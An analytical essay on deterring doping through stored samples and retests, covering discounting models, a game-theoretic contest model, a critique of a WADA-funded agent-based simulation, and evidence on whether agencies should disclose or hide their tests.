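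The threshold is at M = 2k1k2/(k2 + rk1), and it coincides with the best possible date only because of the numbers in the example. If a retest cost 100 instead of 200, the agency could retest everything after 6.7 years with a budget of about 133. More money would still help, up to a budget of 150, because the agency could then wait until year 10.

The ten-year turning point also depends on simple discounting, in which a 5% rate reduces a penalty to nothing after 20 years. With compound discounting at 5%, as in the previous section, the threat would keep growing for the full 20 years that the technology takes to mature. It would peak at ten years only if athletes discounted at about 10.5% a year. Given the ten-year limit on storage, most agencies probably run little risk of keeping samples too long and are much more likely to be short of money.

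### Impatient athletes and patient agencies

Impatience does not favour doping if the agency and the athlete share the same discount rate. A higher rate makes a late penalty matter less to the athlete, but it also lowers the present cost of future retests, so the agency can afford to promise more of them. Suppose that the shared rate rises from 5% to 8%. The weight of a penalty after five years falls from 0.75 to 0.6, but the share of samples that the agency can retest rises from 33% to 42%. These changes cancel out exactly, so the athlete's expected loss stays at 50.

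A higher rate can then reduce doping, because it shrinks the part of the athlete's gain that also comes later, such as sponsorship, and leaves the threat unchanged. If the gain in the example came an average of three years after the doping, the athlete would choose 71% of the maximum dose at a rate of 5% and 67% at a rate of 8%.

This result is strange, and the assumption behind it is hard to defend. An agency's discount rate is roughly the return it can earn on money set aside for later retests, and that return does not rise when athletes become more impatient.

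If the athlete is more impatient than the agency, the two effects no longer cancel out and the agency should retest sooner. Let the agency's rate stay at 5% and the athlete's be 10%. The agency now has to maximise

T × (M − k2T) × (1 − 0.10T)/(1 − 0.05T)

The last fraction gets smaller as T grows, so the best retest date is earlier than year 5. With a budget of 100, it is about 3.8 years, or about 4.4 years with compound discounting. The athlete's impatience reduces the expected loss from 50 to about 33 when the retest is at year 5. Moving the retest to year 3.8 raises it to about 36, so the agency can recover only a small part of the reduction by adapting to impatient athletes.

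### Two athletes and a prize

Goetsch and Salzmann (2019), in *The Impact of Contest Dynamics on Ex Post Doping Audits*, added a second, competing athlete to the model and looked again for the agency's best strategy. The contest affected how much the athletes doped, but the agency's best strategy did not depend on the size of the prize or on how evenly matched the athletes were. Goetsch and Salzmann call this result counterintuitive.

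The reconstruction suggests that this is because the prize affects what an athlete gains from doping, while the agency controls only the expected loss. Whatever the gain, the agency does best by making that loss as large as it can, and the date and probability that do so depend on costs and the budget. If doping were worth twice as much in the example, the athlete would choose 87.5% of the maximum dose instead of 75%, but a retest after five years would still be the agency's best option with 100 per sample.

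The number of athletes affects the strategy, presumably because more samples have to share the same budget. If a budget of 100 had to cover two samples, the formulas would give a retest after two and a half years with a probability of one in seven.

An agency that divides its budget between a rich sport and a poor one still needs to know what athletes in each sport stand to gain, so that it can decide where a retest would prevent the most doping. This choice doesn't arise in the model because its two athletes compete for the same prize.

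### Do people behave as the models predict?

The athlete in these models calculates without error. One way to test that assumption is to have people play a cheating game for money, as Wu and Bayer (2025) did in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, a study of athletes and the coaches or managers who influence them. Each team had a contestant and a manager, who shared the prize. Both said whether they wanted their team to cheat, and chance decided whose wish counted. If an audit caught the team, the contestant paid the whole fine in some treatments, and the manager paid part of it in others.

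The theory predicted that making managers pay would reduce cheating when fines were high. When fines were low, it would increase cheating, because contestants would have less to fear and this would outweigh the managers' added caution. Wu and Bayer found the predicted decrease under high fines but no increase under low fines, even after they added two treatments with still lower fines, where the increase should have been larger.

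People seem to respond to a simple increase in what they stand to lose, but less reliably to effects that depend on several steps of reasoning about other people. This gives the model of stored samples some support, because its main claim is simply that athletes dope less when their expected loss is larger. Choosing the best retest date requires a finer calculation, but an agency does not need to get it exactly right. In the example, retesting after four or six years instead of five reduces the expected loss only from 50 to 48. I am least confident in the prediction about overlong storage, because it requires athletes to see a 14-year threat as weaker than a ten-year one.

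### The missing first test

In the model, the agency freezes each sample without the first analysis that the rules require. To include that analysis, one can read xT/(γβ) as the chance of catching doping that the first test missed. The best date is still M/(2k2). But the first analysis costs money, and if it took 50 out of a budget of 100, the expected loss from the retest would fall from 50 to 12.5.

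In *Time will tell*, Lanfer, Westmattelmann and colleagues (2025) suggest instead changing the rule that agencies must analyse a sample before storing it. They interviewed 13 executives and testing experts from national and regional anti-doping agencies, who named this rule, tight budgets and gaps in knowledge as obstacles to retesting. Lanfer and colleagues argue that dropping the compulsory first analysis could make detection more reliable and deterrence last longer, but that athletes would need stronger procedural protection.

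Under such a rule, the agency should run its only analysis earlier than it would run a retest. Suppose that today's test already catches 20% of athletes on the maximum dose and improves by five percentage points a year. The best date in the example moves from five years to three, because the agency has less to gain by waiting. Even so, dopers that a laboratory could have caught immediately would keep competing for three years.

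### An agency that keeps its word

The athlete in the model believes the announcement. But by the time the retest is due, the doping happened years ago, and spending 200 on a retest cannot prevent it. An agency that cared only about those athletes' doping would skip the retest and save the money. Athletes who foresaw this would ignore the announcement, and both sides would be back in something like the inspection game.

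Inspections deter more violations when the inspector can believably commit to a schedule in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than there are periods to inspect, as in the control of nuclear material. If the inspector follows a random schedule without committing to it, the other side breaks the rules some of the time. If the inspector commits to the same schedule in advance, the other side obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain.

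It is doubtful that anti-doping agencies can make such a promise. *Credibility and Independence of the World Anti-Doping Agency* (Eber, 2002) compares them to central banks, which may promise low inflation and later find it convenient to break the promise. Eber concludes that a tough policy is credible only if WADA is completely independent and its president either detests doping or has a contract that rewards carrying out the announced effort.

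Buechel and colleagues add customers to the inspection game, meaning spectators, sponsors and broadcasters, who leave only if there is a scandal. Organisers then prefer not to find anything, so athletes dope, organisers don't test seriously, and customers stay. Publishing whether serious tests took place, even when the results are negative, makes an outcome without doping possible but does not guarantee it. The incentive not to find anything seems especially strong for retests, since a positive result can create a scandal about an event that everyone had considered finished.

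An agency might keep its promises to protect its reputation with future athletes. This works only if those athletes see fairly soon that the promises were kept. Kuuranne and Saugy warn that after ten years the results may reach a completely new generation of athletes. In any case, Lanfer and colleagues found that agencies differ widely in how they store and retest samples, so athletes can hardly assume a single fixed date and probability of retesting.

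### Progress at a known rate

The model also assumes that tests improve steadily and that everyone knows how fast. In practice they improve in jumps, as the test for metandienone did. Kuuranne and Saugy give a second example, the steroid Oral-Turinabol. When a Russian laboratory began testing for newly found metabolites of the steroid, it got 15 positive results. Testing for the older metabolites would have revealed only five of them.

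Sudden progress in testing need not change the athlete's calculation. Suppose that a perfect test for the maximum dose will arrive all at once, and is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 20 years. The chance that it exists after five years is 25%, the same as with steady improvement. An athlete who knows these odds and cares only about the average outcome would behave the same way in both cases.

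The agency can benefit from sudden progress by waiting to see whether the new test arrives. In the example, it would spend 50 on five years of storage, then retest every sample if the test existed and none if it didn't. The retests would cost 37.5 on average, which is within the budget, and the expected loss for an athlete on the maximum dose would be 150 instead of 50. The agency would need a reserve to pay for all the retests at once, but the larger expected loss is a strong argument against fixing the retest date in advance. The IOC's first retest, after the Beijing Games, followed the arrival of a new test.

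The harder problem is that nobody knows β. An athlete who took Oral-Turinabol before the Russian discovery had no sensible way to estimate it. By giving β a value, the model treats detection by a test that nobody has invented as a known risk, like the chance of an audit. It therefore leaves out ambiguity, which may make some athletes more cautious than the formulas predict and others less.

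## A simulation of athletes under different storage rules

Goetsch and Salzmann could solve their game because it has at most two athletes and every athlete decides by calculation. Real competitions also include people who copy their friends, people who would never dope and people who take a banned substance by mistake. Equations that cover all these people soon become unsolvable, but a computer can simulate how they behave. In an agent-based model, researchers give each simulated person, or agent, a rule for making decisions, let many agents interact over many rounds, and count the outcomes.

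Westmattelmann et al. (2025) built a model of this kind for *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* to study how doping and detection change when an agency stores samples for longer or retests more of them. They used a simulation because no dataset links an agency's storage rules to later doping.

### Who the athletes are

The model has four kinds of athlete, adapted from a simulation of tax evasion:

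- Rational athletes (40%) weigh the costs and benefits of doping.
- Suggestible athletes (30%) are influenced by whether their contacts dope and get away with it.
- Compliant athletes (20%) refuse to dope for moral reasons.
- Erratic athletes (10%) may dope by accident, because they misunderstand the rules or take a contaminated product.

In the model, rational athletes weigh the extra prize money they expect from doping against the expected penalty, much as in the deterrence condition. Each of them also has an attitude to risk, which the condition leaves out.

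The shares of the four types of athlete stay the same in every run, which limits the effect any storage rule can have. Compliant athletes do not need to be deterred, and threats cannot deter athletes who dope by accident. Only the rational and suggestible athletes, 70% of the total, can respond.

### What happens in a round

Each round stands for a year and contains one competition.

1. Everyone ages by a year, and newcomers replace the athletes who retire.
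2. Each athlete decides whether to dope.
3. The athletes compete. Their results depend 40% on short-term fitness, 40% on long-term physical condition and 20% on luck. Doping improves fitness at once, but the benefit fades over the next two rounds and the drug damages the athlete's condition in the longer run.
4. The agency tests the top three and seven other athletes at random. An ordinary test has a 20% chance of catching a doper.
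5. The agency stores some of the ten samples, and the laboratory retests older samples that have reached the end of their storage time.
6. The agency disqualifies, fines and bans the athletes who test positive. The organiser corrects the rankings, including those of past competitions, and redistributes the prize money.
7. The agency publishes its doping figures, and the next round begins.

A ban lasts four rounds. The fine is only 100 tokens in a competition with 100,000 tokens of prize money, so the main penalty for a successful athlete is the ban and the lost winnings.

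Retests become more accurate with time. The chance of catching a doper is 20% after two years, 30% after four and 40% after eight. (The article also gives the increase as ten percentage points every two years, which would make the chance 50% after eight years, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong.) A retest after two years is no more accurate than the first test, so its only advantage is a second chance to catch the same doper. Counting this as a new 20% chance is generous, because a sample that passed a test once will usually pass it again. Westmattelmann et al. also count cases where the drug had already left the body as misses by the first test, and a retest can help with those only if it finds some longer-lasting trace.

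### More storage, slightly less doping

Westmattelmann et al. varied the number of samples that the agency stores and retests (2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 per competition) and the storage time (2, 4, 6 or 8 years). They ran the simulation 20,000 times across these 20 combinations. Doping fell and detection rose when either number increased, and changed most when both did. Longer storage did more to reduce doping, while retesting more samples did more to increase detection.

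They summarised the runs in two formulas, where R is the number of samples retested and S is the number of years in storage:

Share of athletes who dope (%) = 44.78 − 0.38 × √R − 0.62 × √S

Share of athletes detected (%) = −1.09 + 0.66 × √R + 0.41 × √S

The square roots reflect the diminishing returns that Westmattelmann et al. saw when they plotted the results. Extending storage from two years to four lowers doping by 0.36 percentage points, but going from six years to eight lowers it by only 0.23. The table shows what the formulas give for several storage rules.

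| Samples retested | Years stored | Athletes who dope | Athletes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 43.4% | 0.42% |
| 4 | 4 | 42.8% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 2 | 42.7% | 1.58% |
| 2 | 8 | 42.5% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 8 | 41.8% | 2.16% |

Detection is about five times as high under the strongest rule as under the weakest, but doping is only 1.5 percentage points lower. Longer storage accounts for about 0.9 points of that drop and additional retests for about 0.7, so the finding that storage time matters more for deterrence is based on a difference of about 0.2 points.

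In two papers by Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues, earlier versions of the model suggest that other policies have larger effects. *Money Matters* reported that between about 25% and 33% of simulated athletes doped, depending on how steeply the prize money fell from one rank to the next. That range is about five times as wide as the effect of the storage rules. *Testing The Effectiveness Of Anti-Doping Work*, which used a version without retesting, found that making tests more accurate reduced doping most, followed by testing more often and raising fines.

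The storage model also leaves out costs, which determined the best retest date in Goetsch and Salzmann's game. The simulated agency pays for neither storage nor retests, so the simulation can't show how a real agency should divide its budget.

### How much of the variation storage explains

Each run depends heavily on chance, since athletes start with random abilities and the agency randomly selects most of the athletes it tests. According to the article, the number of retests and the storage time together explain 9.5% of the variation in doping between runs.

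Even that figure seems too high. The article prints each coefficient divided by its standard error, which measures how clearly the effect stands out from chance. If each of the 20 combinations had the same number of runs, the values for doping imply that the two measures explain only about 0.9% of the variation. The same calculation for detection reproduces the printed figure of 10.5%, so the method seems sound and the error is probably in the doping results.

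Both effects on doping are still highly statistically significant, but that means less in a simulation than in a survey, because researchers can make almost any effect significant by running the program more times. With 20,000 runs, significance shows that an effect exists in the model, but the effect may be very small.

### Two different levels of doping

Westmattelmann et al. first ran the model with settings meant to represent current practice, in which the agency retests four samples after four years. They report that 26.15% of athletes doped in this baseline. Their formula gives 42.8% for the same settings.

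The gap of almost 17 percentage points is far too large to come from rounding or a poor fit. No combination in the design brings the formula below 41.8%. For detection, the two results nearly agree, at 0.95% in the baseline and 1.05% from the formula. The article does not explain the difference for doping. The baseline may come from runs with other settings, or one of the numbers may be a misprint. The baseline's 26.15% is closer to what earlier versions of the model produced, so the error is more likely to be in the formula's constant.

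If the coefficients are right, the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion that the effect is small. A fall of 1.5 percentage points is about 4% of all doping if 43% of athletes dope, and about 6% if 26% do. But the discrepancy does weaken the claim that the model is realistic. Westmattelmann et al. defend the baseline by noting that it falls within the range of published estimates, which runs from 0 to 66.7% for surveys and from 0 to 48% for biological markers. Those ranges are so wide that they include both 26% and 43%, and would include almost any other result.

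They also compare the 0.95% detection rate with WADA's figures, in which about 1% of tests are positive. But the model's rate is a share of all athletes, most of whom are not tested in a given year, while WADA's is a share of samples. If 26% of athletes dope and a test catches 20% of dopers, about 5% of random tests should be positive, several times the real rate. For 0.8% of tests to be positive with that much doping, a test would have to catch only about 3% of dopers.

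Westmattelmann et al. read the constant of 44.78% as the level of doping without any storage or retesting. This is an extrapolation, because every combination they list includes storage. Extrapolating the detection formula in the same way gives a detection rate of −1.09%, which is impossible, and ordinary tests would catch some dopers anyway. This matters for their advice that agencies without a storage programme can achieve a lot by starting small. The doping formula is useful for comparing storage rules, but it is a poor guide to what an agency gains by introducing storage.

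### Fear or bans

Doping can fall in the model even if no one is afraid of being caught, because the agency bans the dopers it catches for four years and they presumably don't dope while they can't compete. Criminologists call this incapacitation. The strongest storage rule catches about an additional 1.7% of all athletes each year compared with the weakest, so up to an additional 7% could be serving a ban at any time. Depending on how the model counts banned athletes, that could be more than enough to explain a fall of 1.5 points.

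However, bans are probably not the only part of the program that makes long storage effective. If they were, the change that catches more dopers should also reduce doping more. Going from two retests to ten adds about twice as many detections as going from two years of storage to eight, yet it reduces doping less.

Westmattelmann et al. think the fall comes from the athletes' expectations. They conclude that athletes see detection as more certain when storage is longer, and that this outweighs the delay in punishment. But according to the list of settings, each athlete's belief about the chance of detection is set at random, and the article gives no equation connecting this belief to the storage rules, so readers cannot check how longer storage affects an athlete's decision. Running the model again with the bans in place but the athletes' decisions held fixed would show how much of the fall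 is due to deterrence.

### Deterrence as an assumption

Whatever its exact mechanism, the deterrence in the simulation follows from rules the researchers wrote. They programmed rational athletes to avoid doping when they expect to lose more than they gain, and suggestible athletes to consider whether their contacts get away with it. Athletes who follow these rules will dope less if retesting raises their expected losses or exposes their contacts. The simulation calculates how large the reduction would be under those assumptions. It cannot show that real athletes follow such rules, or that they think about stored samples at all. In a survey of 146 elite German athletes, respondents rated storage as only moderately effective.

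The amount of deterrence the simulation showed from longer storage depends on the researchers' assumptions about athletes, which don't affect how real athletes behave. There would have been almost none if the simulated athletes had been programmed to ignore anything more than two years away. There would probably have been more if they had been programmed to feel the dread of waiting that may have made the taxpayers in Trento more honest.

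A simulation like this is still useful for working out what an assumption implies, especially when people influence each other. A retest that catches one athlete may also discourage suggestible friends, who then set a different example to their own contacts, and the total effect is hard to guess without a computer. In this model, a fivefold increase in detection doesn't reduce doping a lot, which might surprise someone who believes that athletes respond to later detection. The effect could be small because, even under the strongest rule, only about 2% of athletes are caught each year when some 42% are doping.

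The model may also understate what retesting can do. Its agency chooses samples without intelligence about who is doping, whereas real agencies can target suspects. Westmattelmann et al. made this simplification because agencies publish very little about how they choose samples. Their model also leaves out whistleblowers, education and false positives, and it keeps each athlete's moral attitudes fixed over time.

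Westmattelmann et al. acknowledge the main limitation, writing that their results should "not be treated as empirical evidence" and calling them quantitative indications that may guide agencies. This describes their work more accurately than their claims in the abstract, where they call the findings "quantitative evidence" that storage improves deterrence, and in the conclusion, where they state that longer storage effectively deters doping.

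*The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* discloses that WADA funded the research through its social science grant programme. One of the five authors, Andrea Petróczi, belongs to WADA's working group on the prevalence of doping. *Unlocking the black box*, the University of Münster's public record of a WADA-funded project on simulating storage and retesting, gives the project's dates as November 2021 to October 2023. WADA has an obvious interest in a finding that storage deters athletes, since its rules provide for storage. The coefficients are not very favourable to the policy, so there is little reason to suspect that the funding influenced the simulation itself, but the conclusions are more favourable than the numbers justify. The raw data are available from the authors on request, and the runs with four retests and four years of storage would show which of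 the two levels of doping is correct.

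## When hiding a test deters more than announcing it

The simulation assigned each athlete a random belief about the chance of detection. Real athletes form that belief partly from what agencies tell them, so an agency can strengthen or weaken the threat by changing what it discloses, without running extra tests.

### What an agency can hide

An agency can hide that a test exists, which drugs the test detects, or whose samples the agency will analyse. Even the agency does not know about tests that scientists have yet to invent.

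A test can't deter athletes who don't suspect it exists, even if it catches them. If a laboratory develops a test for a steroid and tells no one, every athlete who was going to take the steroid still takes it. The agency gets positive results, but deterrence begins only when other athletes hear about them. Publishing every detail, however, lets athletes plan around the test. To deter doping in general, the agency has to convince athletes that its programme can find things they don't expect, without telling them what those things are.

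Keeping the choice of samples secret can deter doping in the same way. Suppose an agency can afford to retest 30 of 100 stored samples. If it announced in advance which 30, the athletes who gave the other 70 would have no retest to fear. The International Olympic Committee therefore has a good reason to keep its selection secret before a Games. Disclosing it afterwards can't change whether those athletes doped, but it could show later athletes which sports and countries the committee tends to choose.

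### Speeding drivers and ten drugs

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asked whether schools should tell pupils exactly what an exam will cover, a question that also arises with evaluations of AI models. He compared this to telling drivers where police are posted. If there are few police and drivers don't know where they are, drivers may risk speeding everywhere. Announcing the locations at least makes them slow down in those places. If there are many police, or the fine is high compared with the benefit of speeding, secrecy works better because drivers slow down on every road. Lazear concluded that pupils who find learning hard need to know exactly what the test requires.

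The same reasoning applies to drugs. Suppose there are ten drugs, each worth 1 to an athlete, and the agency can test for three of them. If it names the three, athletes avoid those and take the other seven, as long as an athlete loses more than 1 from a positive test. If it hides its choice, there is a three in ten chance that it tests for any given drug. If an athlete loses 5 for each drug found, the expected loss per drug is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is more than the drug is worth, so athletes avoid all ten. If the loss is 3, the expected loss is only 0.9, so they take all ten.

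The agency can also disclose part of its plan. If an athlete who is caught loses 3, the agency could announce that it will test for three drugs from a list of eight, without saying which three. An athlete who uses any one of the eight then has an expected loss of 3/8 × 3 = 1.125, which is enough to deter use of them all. The table compares the options.

| Loss for each drug found | Drugs deterred if the agency names the three | Drugs deterred if it hides its choice among all ten | Drugs deterred with the best shortlist |
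|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

A shortlist works by concentrating a weak threat until it is strong enough to deter. In related work on policing, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) concluded in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that periods of especially intense surveillance can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime.

Hiding looks better still if athletes differ in what they stand to gain. Suppose the gain from each drug varies evenly between 0 and 2 across athletes, and the loss is 3. Naming three drugs prevents all use of those three, or 30% of the total. Hiding the choice makes the expected loss 0.9 for each of the ten drugs, which deters the 45% of athletes whose gain from that drug is smaller.

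### Switching to another drug

In these sums, each drug is a separate offence with its own penalty. But an athlete loses about as much from a ban whether the laboratory finds one drug or several. With a single loss of 5, an athlete who wanted all ten drugs would gain 10 by taking them, and would take them even though detection was certain.

Most athletes presumably don't want all ten drugs, and if several have the same effect, an athlete may want only one. Announcing the tests is then nearly useless, because an athlete who knows which three drugs the agency tests for picks one of the other seven. The shortlist of eight also fails, because two drugs remain safe. Hiding the choice among all ten still works if the loss is 5, because the athlete can't tell which drugs are safe.

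Announcing the tests does achieve something if the untested drugs are weaker. Suppose three drugs are worth 1 each to an athlete and the other seven are worth 0.6. If the agency announces tests for the three strong drugs, athletes switch to a weak one and gain 0.6 instead of 1. But the agency can do better by hiding its choice and testing for the strong drugs more often. If an athlete who is caught loses 3, the agency could test for each strong drug 40% of the time and each weak one about 26% of the time, which still adds up to three tests. The expected losses are then 1.2 for a strong drug and about 0.77 for a weak one, both larger than the gains, so the athlete takes nothing. If the agency tested for all ten equally often, the expected loss would be 0.9 for each, and the athlete would take a strong drug.

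The limit of three tests is a simplification. Laboratories routinely screen for many drugs at once, so the model fits best where an additional test is expensive and an agency orders it for only some samples. The model also assumes that athletes know how many drugs exist and how many the agency can test for. They can then calculate the odds that the agency will test for a given drug without knowing which drugs it chose, which real athletes usually cannot do.

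### When the odds are unknown too

Economists use "risk" for a situation where people know the probabilities and "ambiguity" for one where they don't. Horovitz and Segal, in *The Ambiguous Nature of Ambiguity and Crime Control*, explain the difference with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 blue ones. Another holds 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Most people who can win $100 by drawing a red ball choose the urn with known proportions, although they have no reason to think the other contains fewer red balls. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

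Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, harmless, and beneficial uncertainty in law*, find that risk-neutral people, who care only about the average outcome, are indifferent to uncertainty about detection that comes from variation in enforcement resources. If vagueness about testing deters athletes, it must therefore do so through their attitude to uncertainty.

That attitude can also make vagueness backfire. Suppose athletes know only that the chance of a positive retest is between 5% and 35%. We can model their reaction simply as a weighted average of the best and worst cases. A pessimist who gives the worst case, 35%, a weight of 70% acts as if the chance were 26%. An optimist who gives it a weight of 30% acts as if the chance were 14%.

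Suppose doping is worth 100 to an athlete and the true chance of a positive retest is 20%. If a positive retest means a loss of 450, announcing the true chance deters nobody, because the expected loss is only 90. Keeping the chance vague deters a pessimist who puts it at 26% and so expects to lose 117. If the loss is 600 instead, announcing the chance deters everyone, because the expected loss is 120. Keeping it vague would then fail to deter an optimist who puts it at 14% and expects to lose only 84. An agency with a weak threat therefore has more to gain from vagueness than one with a strong threat. Athletes may work this out and take an agency's silence as a sign that its tests are poor.

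How people respond to ambiguity depends on the level of risk as well as their temperament. Horovitz and Segal draw on experiments in which people facing a loss avoided ambiguity when the loss was unlikely and preferred it when the loss was likely. A plausible explanation, known as boundary effects, is that a guess of 5% can be far too low but not far too high, so doubt makes the loss seem more likely. When the guess is 95%, doubt mostly makes the loss seem less likely. Most athletes probably have a low chance of a positive retest, so boundary effects favour keeping that chance vague. Horovitz and Segal warn, however, that offenders tend to be risk-seeking and may therefore mind ambiguity less than other people.

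### What experiments found

Harel and Segal (1999), in *Criminal Law and Behavioral Law and Economics*, used psychological findings to argue that criminals prefer known odds of detection and uncertain sentences. The legal system instead makes sentences fairly predictable and detection uncertain, which they thought deters well. In anti-doping, athletes can also look up the length of a ban but can only guess at their chance of testing positive.

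Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004), in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, tested the idea with 44 students in Jerusalem. In each of 27 rounds, a student could keep 40 shekels (about $8) or take another 30 and risk being caught and fined 45 to 60 shekels on average. Taking the extra money was always the better choice on average. At the end, the researchers paid each student for two randomly selected rounds.

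In some rounds students knew the chance of detection, for example 30%. In others a coin toss would decide whether it was 20% or 40%. In the remaining rounds it was also 20% or 40%, but students were not told how likely each was. The table shows how often they took the money, combining rounds with different information about the fine.

| Average chance of detection | Known chance | Coin toss between two chances | Two chances, odds unknown |
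|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 59% | 62% |
| 30% | 44% | 36% | 24% |
| 50% | 20% | 13% | 10% |
| All rounds | 45% | 36% | 32% |

Students took the money less often when the chance of detection was less clear. But most of the fall came when a known chance was replaced by a coin toss between two chances, such as 20% and 40%. That coin toss amounts to a 30% chance, so the students were avoiding complicated odds rather than unknown ones. The further fall from the coin toss to unknown odds was only marginally significant, and at a 10% chance of detection there was no such fall. This fits poorly with the theory of boundary effects, which predicts that ambiguity would deter most at 10%.

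Uncertainty about the fine also made students more cautious, contrary to Harel's earlier prediction that people would prefer uncertain penalties. Baker and colleagues suggest that the students saw the possible fine as making the 30 shekels a less certain gain, not as a separate loss. The stakes were small and the "offence" harmed nobody, so the experiment is better evidence of how people react to unclear odds than of how they would react to the threat of a career-ending ban.

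Later research used more realistic offences. *Ambiguity and legal compliance* (Barnum and Nagin, 2021) reviews three earlier studies with conflicting results. In a tax experiment by Casey and Scholz, ambiguity made people more honest when the chance of detection was around 10% and less honest when it was around 90%. A 2011 study led by Thomas Loughran found a similar pattern in young offenders' beliefs about arrest, with ambiguity deterring at low risks and the effect reversing at higher ones. That study did not measure ambiguity directly, but Pickett and colleagues did in 2016 and found no significant deterrent effect, although the perceived chance of arrest did deter.

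Barnum and Nagin then surveyed 1,147 American drivers. Each watched three videos of a car speeding on a motorway, estimated the chance of a ticket, rated how sure they were of that estimate on a six-point scale, and gave the chance that they would drive that fast themselves. On average, each step towards "very unsure" lowered the stated chance of speeding by 2.5 percentage points, a little less than the effect of raising the perceived chance of a ticket by ten points.

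Nearly all of this came from estimates of 18% or lower, where each step in ambiguity lowered the chance of speeding by 3.4 points. At higher estimates, ambiguity apparently stops deterring speeding but doesn't encourage it. Barnum and Nagin write that it does encourage speeding there, but their own coefficients add up to a fall of about 0.9 points per step.

Their result supports vagueness about retests if athletes think that a positive retest is unlikely. But the drivers only reported what they intended to do, and Barnum and Nagin didn't randomly vary how sure they were. Another result suggests that ambiguity may be hard to create. Before the videos, half of the drivers read that budget cuts had reduced police patrols, and the rest read that a new governor would increase them. The choice of text changed drivers' estimates of the risk considerably but had little consistent effect on how sure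 they were. People who drove more often were also surer of their estimates. An athlete who has taken dozens of tests may likewise be surer of the risk than administrators want.

### Tests that nobody can rehearse against

In *Lance Armstrong and the Prisoners' Dilemma of Doping in Professional Sports*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2012) gives an argument for stored samples that doesn't depend on keeping a secret. He argues that people who develop new performance-enhancing drugs know which tests laboratories run and can check beforehand that a drug passes them. They can't do this with a test that doesn't exist yet, so athletes can't assume that a drug undetectable today will stay that way.

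Once a test is published, everyone knows which of the ten drugs it detects. Designers then look for an eleventh that it misses, and they will eventually find one by trial and error. They can't try a drug against a test that doesn't exist yet, but they can still make informed guesses, for example that a drug very similar to a natural hormone will be harder to detect than one with an unusual structure.

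Athletes cannot prepare properly for a future test, as Schneier argues, but they may not fear one that seems unlikely or far off. Schneier doesn't expect retesting to end the contest between dopers and testers. He thinks athletes will keep doping because they cannot trust their rivals to stay clean, and that drugs were ahead of the tests when he wrote.

A future test may also frighten athletes less than a secret one for a psychological reason. According to *Uncertainty Revisited*, people are more willing to bet on a future die toss than on one that has already happened, although the odds are the same. A secret test is like the past toss because whether it exists is already settled, while a future test is like the toss still to come. If athletes react as people do with dice, they will gamble more readily against a future test than against a secret one with the same chance of catching them.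 I don't know of an experiment that has tried this with doping, and the effect could be much weaker when a career is at stake.

### Two surprises

Tetrahydrogestrinone (THG) was a steroid that standard tests missed. In June 2003 an American athletics coach anonymously sent the US Anti-Doping Agency a used syringe containing traces of it. A laboratory in Los Angeles identified the drug and developed a test, and the agency had athletes' existing samples reanalysed before it announced the discovery that October. Athletes who had used THG had no warning of the test, so it could catch them but came too late to deter them.

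A cautious athlete might later conclude from this that even a drug unknown to the authorities can become detectable within months. But the laboratory had needed the syringe, so an athlete could equally conclude that the steroid had worked and that the mistake was letting too many people know about it. The case probably made large doping networks look riskier, but it may have done less to worry athletes with one trusted supplier.

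CERA, sold as Mircera, is the newer form of EPO whose blood test prompted the first Olympic retest. It was a licensed medicine, so scientists didn't need an informer to learn that it existed. Schneier reports that it reached the medical and sports markets in 2007 and that tests existed by 2008. The Italian rider Riccardo Riccò tested positive for it during that year's Tour de France. Later athletes could draw a more specific lesson from this case than from THG. A new medicine may be undetectable for only a year or so, and a sample taken in that year may still be in storage when a test becomes available.

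An athlete might use such cases to estimate how long a new drug will go undetected. Schneier writes that tests for THG and another designer steroid, madol, arrived within two years of the drugs' introduction into sport. The athlete's risk may be lower than this short delay suggests, because such cases include only drugs that were eventually detected. If other designer steroids have escaped detection for 20 years, the true average delay is longer.

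Each surprise also makes the next one harder, at least for the same drug. Athletes who learn that laboratories can find CERA can go back to small doses of ordinary EPO, which the biological passport may miss. A surprise deters doping as a whole only if athletes conclude that other tests they don't know about may exist or may soon be developed. Neither case shows how many athletes drew that conclusion and how many changed drugs instead.

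### Secrecy and the right to contest a result

Schneier considers it a serious problem that athletes accused after a retest of old samples cannot defend themselves, because it is too late to give another sample. He suggests, partly as a practical measure, that worried athletes could regularly deposit urine with a third party. Athletes can normally ask for an analysis of a second bottle filled at the same time, which helps to expose laboratory errors but doesn't help an athlete who took a banned substance by accident.

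Such accidents happen. Schneier gives the example of Alain Baxter, a British skier who lost an Olympic bronze medal in 2002 after using a nasal inhaler that contained a form of methamphetamine. Baxter could at least identify the inhaler. An athlete who learns of a positive test eight years later may not remember which products they used that month, and is unlikely to have kept a contaminated food supplement for a laboratory to examine. Innocent athletes therefore also have reason to fear retests, and good behaviour cannot completely remove that fear.

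Secret methods create a different difficulty, because outside scientists cannot check a test they know nothing about. Heuberger and colleagues made this complaint about the software for the biological passport. Secrecy may also make an agency seem less fair. In the tax experiments, the students in Vienna who waited for news of their audits paid more tax but thought less of the authorities' fairness. An agency that loses athletes' trust may also lose their help, and the THG case began with a tip from inside the sport.

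The objection is much weaker against hiding who will be tested than against hiding the evidence. Baker and colleagues recall a New York judge who tossed a coin in 1982 to decide between 20 and 30 days in jail. The public was outraged, and the judge received an official censure. Yet people generally accept random tax audits, which also leave punishment partly to chance. If the test is sound, an athlete has little to complain about when the agency randomly selects their sample for a retest.

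Horovitz and Segal recommend keeping detection vague but making trials clear and public, so that defendants still get a fair hearing. They reason that people seem to dislike ambiguity about unlikely losses and welcome it about likely ones. Detection is usually unlikely, while conviction is likely once a case reaches court. In the United States, police cleared 16.3% of reported property crimes in 2005, generally by charging someone, while federal courts convicted about 89% of defendants in 2003.

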